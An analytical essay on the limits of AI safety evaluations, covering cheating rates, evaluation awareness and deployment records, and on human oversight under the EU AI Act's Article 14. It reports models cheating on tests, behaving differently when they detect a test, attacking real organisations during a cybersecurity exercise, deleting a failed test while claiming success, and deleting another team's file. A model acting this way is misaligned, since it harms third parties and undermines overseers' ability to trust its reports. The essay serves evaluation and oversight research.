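Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that the company calls a model safer than its predecessor when the model scores better on a set of constructed tests. Such a score predicts behaviour in use only if the tests resemble use in every way that affects the model's behaviour.

Small differences in a test's setup can greatly change how often models cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that 37.1% of the passes under the standard prompt involved cheating. Two earlier audits of models on similar tasks had found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful attempts. The overall cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the models were told not to cheat, given a list of forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant failure.

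Agents can also cheat more often when they work with other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments in which agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A developer who tests agents one at a time could therefore measure the cheating rate correctly for single agents but greatly underestimate it for teams.

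A model's belief that it is being tested is another such difference. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as a system's ability to recognise when someone is testing it. Evaluation invariance is how far the system's behaviour stays the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Awareness makes a test unrepresentative only if that belief changes the system's behaviour.

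In some tests, models now very often consider whether they are being evaluated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes results from testing models before their release. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of runs of one test. The figure doesn't show how often the model believed it was being evaluated, or whether considering it changed the model's behavior.

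A larger sample doesn't solve the problem if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it detects a test, and otherwise misbehaves once in 1,000 uses. If it detects the test in 96% of test runs and never mistakes real use for a test, its failure rate will be 40 per million in the test and 1,000 per million in real use. A test of 1,000 runs will have a 96% chance of finding no failures. A test of a million runs will find about 40 failures and give a precise estimate that is 25 times too low.

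If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, the informative runs are those in which it suspects nothing. With a 96% rate of suspicion, 1,000 runs without a failure include only about 40 such runs. Zero failures in 40 runs is consistent with a failure rate of up to 7% when the model suspects nothing. Even those 40 runs could mislead, because the model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and because scenarios that arouse no suspicion may be unusual in other ways.

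### Which way awareness changes behaviour

Awareness of being tested could also make a model look worse than it would be in use. In July 2026 AISI gave an earlier model, Mythos 5, a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

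When AISI replayed the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). It might not have behaved better if it had known that the people were real, because it also attacked frequently in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

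Nine failures in 43 runs are more than enough to show that the behaviour occurs. The 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 10% to 36%, but that range applies only to this exercise, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards off.

Newer models behaved better, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being tested explains this. Either would lower failure rates, so the rates alone can't settle the disagreement.

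To measure whether test awareness affects what its models do, Anthropic's reviewers examined signals inside the models during automated safety tests. According to cheema, they linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much those choices changed, or in which direction. A model might have been more careful in some transcripts and more reckless in others. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

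A more informative experiment would compare failure rates across several versions of the same task that differ in realism. If models suspected a test less often in the more realistic versions but failed at the same rate, their awareness of being tested would matter less. Even then, training may have simply taught models to do well on the safety benchmarks that companies report, a problem that *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises.

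### Evidence from real use

Records of real use avoid the problem of matching a test to deployment, at least for the users and tasks they cover. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the set.

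With so many sessions, sampling error is only about 0.3 percentage points either way. But the sessions came from a public dataset and the traffic of Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study, so other programmers may see different rates.

A large number of records doesn't help if most of them gave the model no chance to fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, mainly from tests and training, for cases in which Claude broke into real outside systems. The search found four, or about one in 120 million, but few of those transcripts came from cybersecurity tests with internet access. An earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents, or about one in 47,000. That search missed a group of relevant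 transcripts, one of which contained the fourth incident.

Public complaints can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because there is no usable count of the total interactions they came from. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 unverified reports of agents misbehaving and rates 121 of them as severe. Developers can still use the collection to find kinds of failure that their tests don't cover.

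When developers learn about failures from real use, those failures do real harm. A developer can limit the harm by releasing a model to a small group first and reviewing what happens. If reviewers would catch every failure and see none in 100,000 uses, the failure rate for that group is probably below three in 100,000. Jones and colleagues suggest applying their forecasts at this stage too, by tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries. The developer could then see the risk rising before the first failure. This wouldn't require assuming that test queries resemble real ones, though the developer would still have to assume that future users will resemble current ones.

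### Ranking models on 25 scenarios

Buyers who can't collect such records may turn to public rankings. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026. It includes a ranking of 20 models by how often their agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was using.

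OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and its GPT-6.2 Sol had 1.1%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest rate. Gemini 4 Neon had the lowest rate of Google's Gemini 4 models, 8.0%.

Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, but repeats mostly improve the estimate for that scenario and don't show how the agent would behave in a different one. If a model cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24, its score would be 4%, almost the same as Opus 5.5's. Removing that scenario would lower the score to zero, and adding a second one like it would raise the score to 7.7%. The published interval for Opus 5.5, from 1.2% to 7.8%, is about as wide as that range.

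The ranking is good evidence for large differences. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.2 Astra are 62 points apart, while the random choice of 25 scenarios gives Flash's score a standard error of at most about 10 points. Astra and Sol are only 0.3 points apart, so a few new scenarios could easily change their order. The difference between Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon is also uncertain, but both faced the same scenarios, so comparing them scenario by scenario might be more conclusive than comparing their separate intervals.

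A model that never cheated in 25 randomly chosen scenarios could still cheat in up to 11% of scenarios of the same kind. Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios to study cheating, so the rates don't predict how often an agent will cheat in an ordinary week at a particular company.

The ranking also covers only one kind of failure. According to Faisal, Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A company whose agents read email from strangers might reasonably care more about that result than about the cheating rate.

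## The EU rule that overseers must know a system's limits

No test catches every failure, so lawmakers often want a person to watch an AI system while it is in use. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires this for high-risk systems and expects the person to know what the system can and can't do. Trials suggest that this knowledge is hard to teach, and that people who have it still accept many wrong answers.

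### What the law asks, and of whom

The Act treats a system as high-risk if it serves a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III, such as education or credit scoring, or is part of certain products with their own EU safety rules, listed in Annex I. The European Commission has estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*).

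Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Under paragraph 4, the provider must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- (a) to understand what the system can and can't do (its "relevant capacities and limitations") and watch for unexpected performance;
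- (b) to "remain aware" that people may trust its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
- (c) to interpret the output correctly;
- (d) to disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all;
- (e) to stop the system safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out separate duties for deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support. They must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Neither article sets a test that an overseer has to pass.

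The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives the rules' start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

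A weaker duty already applies to all AI systems, including ordinary chatbots. The amended Article 4, as quoted in the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's guide *AI literacy*, requires providers and deployers to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff. They don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level, and the law requires no standard course or certificate. A company could probably comply and still have employees who can't spot an AI system's mistakes.

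### Training

A few minutes of reading can make people more suspicious of an AI without making them better at judging it. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian school students eight maths puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT. Half of the answers were wrong. Beforehand, 19 students spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it. The other 17 read only a general introduction.

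People who read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% in the control group. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a useful effect (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27 percentage points fewer wrong answers accepted to 13 more). Readers of the longer text also rejected 37% of the right answers, compared with 19% in the control group, and chance is a less likely explanation for that difference (*p* = 0.025). The text also seems not to have taught what is most relevant to Article 14, since its readers did not report learning significantly more about ChatGPT's limitations than the control group did.

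Longer courses may work better, but people who take them can still be misled. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training. They worked through six fictional cases and could consult GPT-4o. Some doctors received suggestions without errors, while others received suggestions to which the researchers had added serious mistakes. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

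Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. The other group had correct advice, so part of the gap between the groups may come from that help rather than from harm done by the mistakes.

Training people to use a tool can also encourage them to use it too much, as it may have done for the BCG consultants who were less accurate when given an overview of prompting. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) found that users' mistakes spread into a chatbot's replies and made both its advice and the users' final work worse. Lessons on AI and prompting improved the advice but did not stop the mistakes from spreading. So an overseer who treats the AI's agreement as confirmation may only be seeing their own mistake repeated.

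Article 14 requires overseers to know the limits of the specific system they oversee, which general courses don't teach. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests giving users reports on how a model is likely to behave, because a benchmark score of 85% means little to most people. Such reports would need careful testing, because when Stringham and colleagues taught people where GPT-3.5 was weak, their predictions of its performance improved for elementary mathematics but became much worse for moral questions.

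### Displaying uncertainty

A system could also warn overseers about individual answers by showing how uncertain it is. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 Americans who had degrees but no medical jobs. Each participant answered eight hard medical questions, reading GPT-4o-mini's answer to each question first. Half of GPT-4o-mini's answers were wrong. Participants could also search the web and follow links.

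One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on uncertain words. None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. People who saw a score for each step checked less. They opened links on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% for the group that saw no uncertainty information.

The table compares these displays with Puppart and Aru's text. In each cell, the first figure is for people without the remedy and the second for people with it.

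| Remedy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Short text about ChatGPT | 81% → 63% | 56% → 49% |
| One score for the whole answer | 83% → 77% | 52% → 55% |
| A score for each reasoning step | 83% → 82% | 52% → 52% |
| Shading on uncertain words | 83% → 89% | 52% → 57% |

A good remedy would raise the first percentage and lower the second, but none of these did both. The text made students accept less of everything, and the shading made people accept more. Better scores might have helped more. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept scores that were often overconfident, because current methods produce such scores.

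Explanations worked much better in a test with logic questions from the American law school entrance exam. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used a model that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, and those who also saw its probabilities scored 47.0%. With explanations written by a language model, people scored 72.5%, above the model's own 60%. They accepted 89.2% of its right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. Judging from the published statistics, the study had only about 80 to 90 participants, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

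Explanations may have helped here because a reader can check a short logical argument from the text itself. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. Many high-risk decisions don't meet that condition. For example, an overseer can't confirm from an explanation that an applicant will repay a loan.

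### Feedback on past accuracy

People learn to tell good advisers from bad ones if they find out the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer science and logic questions and then discuss five of them with an adviser, usually a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for.

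Across the experiments, people who received feedback followed consistently right advisers 67% of the time and consistently wrong ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people showed no sign of noticing which advisers were better.

Even feedback had a limited effect. In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. For some of them, the model was wrong in all of the first four conversations. When it disagreed with these students again in the fifth, 61% adopted its answer. The researchers had chosen a question each student was unsure about, and estimated that about 40% of students would have switched by chance.

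Overseers of high-risk systems may get no feedback on their decisions. A bank that turns down a loan applicant, for example, never learns whether that person would have repaid. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires anyone to tell overseers how their past decisions turned out.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

A person can also commit to a decision before seeing the system's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a technique that *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) credits to Buçinca and colleagues (2021). According to *AI Watchdog*, forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do for single decisions. But three versions of forcing failed in a later test with 373 people who judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. The failure was clearest among participants who did not enjoy effortful thinking.

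Suppose an overseer decides yes-or-no cases before seeing the AI's answers. The overseer gets 80% right, the AI gets 90% right, and their mistakes are independent. In 100 cases, the overseer would disagree with the AI on eight of its ten mistakes, but also on 18 of the 90 cases it gets right. An overseer who always kept their first answer would therefore be right less often than the AI alone. Deciding first is still useful because it shows which 26 cases need a closer look, but the organisation has to provide the time and evidence to review them.

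Other remedies have similar drawbacks. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites an experiment in which highlighting uncertain words or withholding direct answers reduced over-reliance on the AI, but often took more time and did not reliably help people follow it only when they should.

### Why a good record makes errors easier to miss

The better a system performs, the less often its overseer finds anything to correct. In a 1993 flight-simulation experiment, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh found that people caught fewer failures of an automated system when its reliability had stayed constant than when it had varied. This happened when people had other tasks to do at the same time, as most overseers do.

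There is little evidence on people who review AI agents' work over long periods, but the first experiment by Jones and colleagues shows a similar pattern with a chatbot. In the fifth conversation, the chatbot argued for a wrong answer with some students. It persuaded 23 of the 24 who had seen it be right four times, and 15 of the 21 who had seen it be right only twice. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time.

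Most students trusted the model from the start. When it disagreed with them in the first conversation, it persuaded 80% of those in the first group and 77% of those in the second. By the fourth conversation, the figures were 95% and 54%. Mistakes seem to have reduced people's trust more than successes increased it, so a long record without mistakes may be risky mainly because nothing in it keeps people alert.

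An overseer can also stop checking for sensible reasons. Suppose a check takes five minutes and a missed error wastes 200 minutes. Checking saves time only if the chance of an error is above 2.5%. Someone who starts with no idea of the error rate and sees *n* good outputs in a row can estimate the chance that the next one contains an error as 1/(*n* + 2). That estimate falls below 2.5% after 39 good outputs, although such a record is still consistent with an error rate of up to 7%.

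Once overseers stop checking, they can't tell errors from successes, and their confidence keeps growing without new evidence. If the errors hurt someone else, such as a rejected job applicant, overseers have even less reason to spend the five minutes checking.

### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

An organisation can plant errors to find out how many its reviewers catch. Airports do this by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. The trial with doctors used a version of this method, with mistakes inserted into GPT-4o's suggestions.

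If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the detection rate is 60%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. If the reviewer catches 60 of 100, the interval narrows to about 50% to 70%. A reviewer who catches all 20 planted errors could still be missing one in seven errors in general.

The detection rate also helps to estimate how many real errors go unnoticed. If the same reviewer finds nine real errors in a month, the best estimate of the total is 9/0.6, or 15, including six that the reviewer missed. The ends of the interval for 20 planted errors give totals of about 11 and 25.

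The organisation can repeat the exercise after several months of good output to find out whether attention fades. Twenty planted errors each time would be too few, because a difference as large as 16 caught the first time and 10 the second would arise by chance about one time in ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 50%, the organisation would need about 40 planted errors in each period.

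The planted errors have to resemble the system's real ones, including those that read well. They should also be rare, because a reviewer who finds one every ten minutes will be more alert than usual. If one output in every 100 contains a planted error, planting 20 errors takes 2,000 outputs. Somebody must remove any planted errors the reviewer misses before they affect a real person.

The organisation should also include outputs it knows are correct, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error but be useless.

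Telling reviewers afterwards which errors they missed gives them feedback that their ordinary work lacks. It also regularly shows them the system appearing to fail, which may keep them checking. But they may learn to look only for the kinds of error that the organisation plants.

Article 14 generally requires two people to separately verify each match made by a system that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. There are exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. If each person catches 60% of errors and their misses are independent, together they catch 84%. They will catch fewer if they tend to miss the same errors or if each relies on the other to look carefully.

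### A duty to design or a burden on the overseer

Article 14 appears to be the first rule in EU law to mention a cognitive bias, namely automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because the article requires effective oversight, providers must take steps to make this bias less likely, beyond warning about it in the instructions. If overseers keep accepting wrong outputs, a court could treat this as evidence that the provider failed to take those steps, and the provider could face a substantial fine.

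On this reading, naming the bias shows designers what to design against, and they have some influence over it. In one experiment, for example, people were less likely to hand all the work to an AI described as a "black box" than to one given a humanlike name.

The article's wording can also be read less favourably, because it asks only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the bias, and awareness may not change what they do. Most of the students whose adviser had been wrong four times in a row still took its advice. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that many causes of automation bias, such as workload, tiredness and whether anyone holds the overseer accountable, depend on the deployer, while the article places the duty to enable awareness on the provider. They think deployers should share this duty where they control the causes. Paying people for accuracy made them more careful with wrong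 advice about films, but an overseer can't arrange such payments alone.

Proving that an overseer was biased would be difficult, because one bad decision is rarely enough and people may disagree about which decisions were bad. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider promises that it will select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, which breaks the promise. But a system that gave every candidate the same 35% chance would pick fewer women than men about 41% of the time, so the overseer can't tell from 20 candidates whether the system is unfair.

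The rule could also make overseers trust a system too little. A provider that fears a fine for automation bias may encourage overseers to reject outputs, including good ones, and Article 14 doesn't mention algorithm aversion. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted some extra human error in exchange for keeping people in charge. The people harmed by such errors include applicants whom the system correctly approved but an overseer wrongly rejected.

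The trials support a duty to design more than a duty to be aware, because short lessons and displayed scores had little effect, while feedback and checkable explanations changed what people accepted. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI. The standards could also call for deployers to report how many planted errors their overseers catch and how many good outputs they reject. A regulator could check both numbers without proving what any overseer was aware of.
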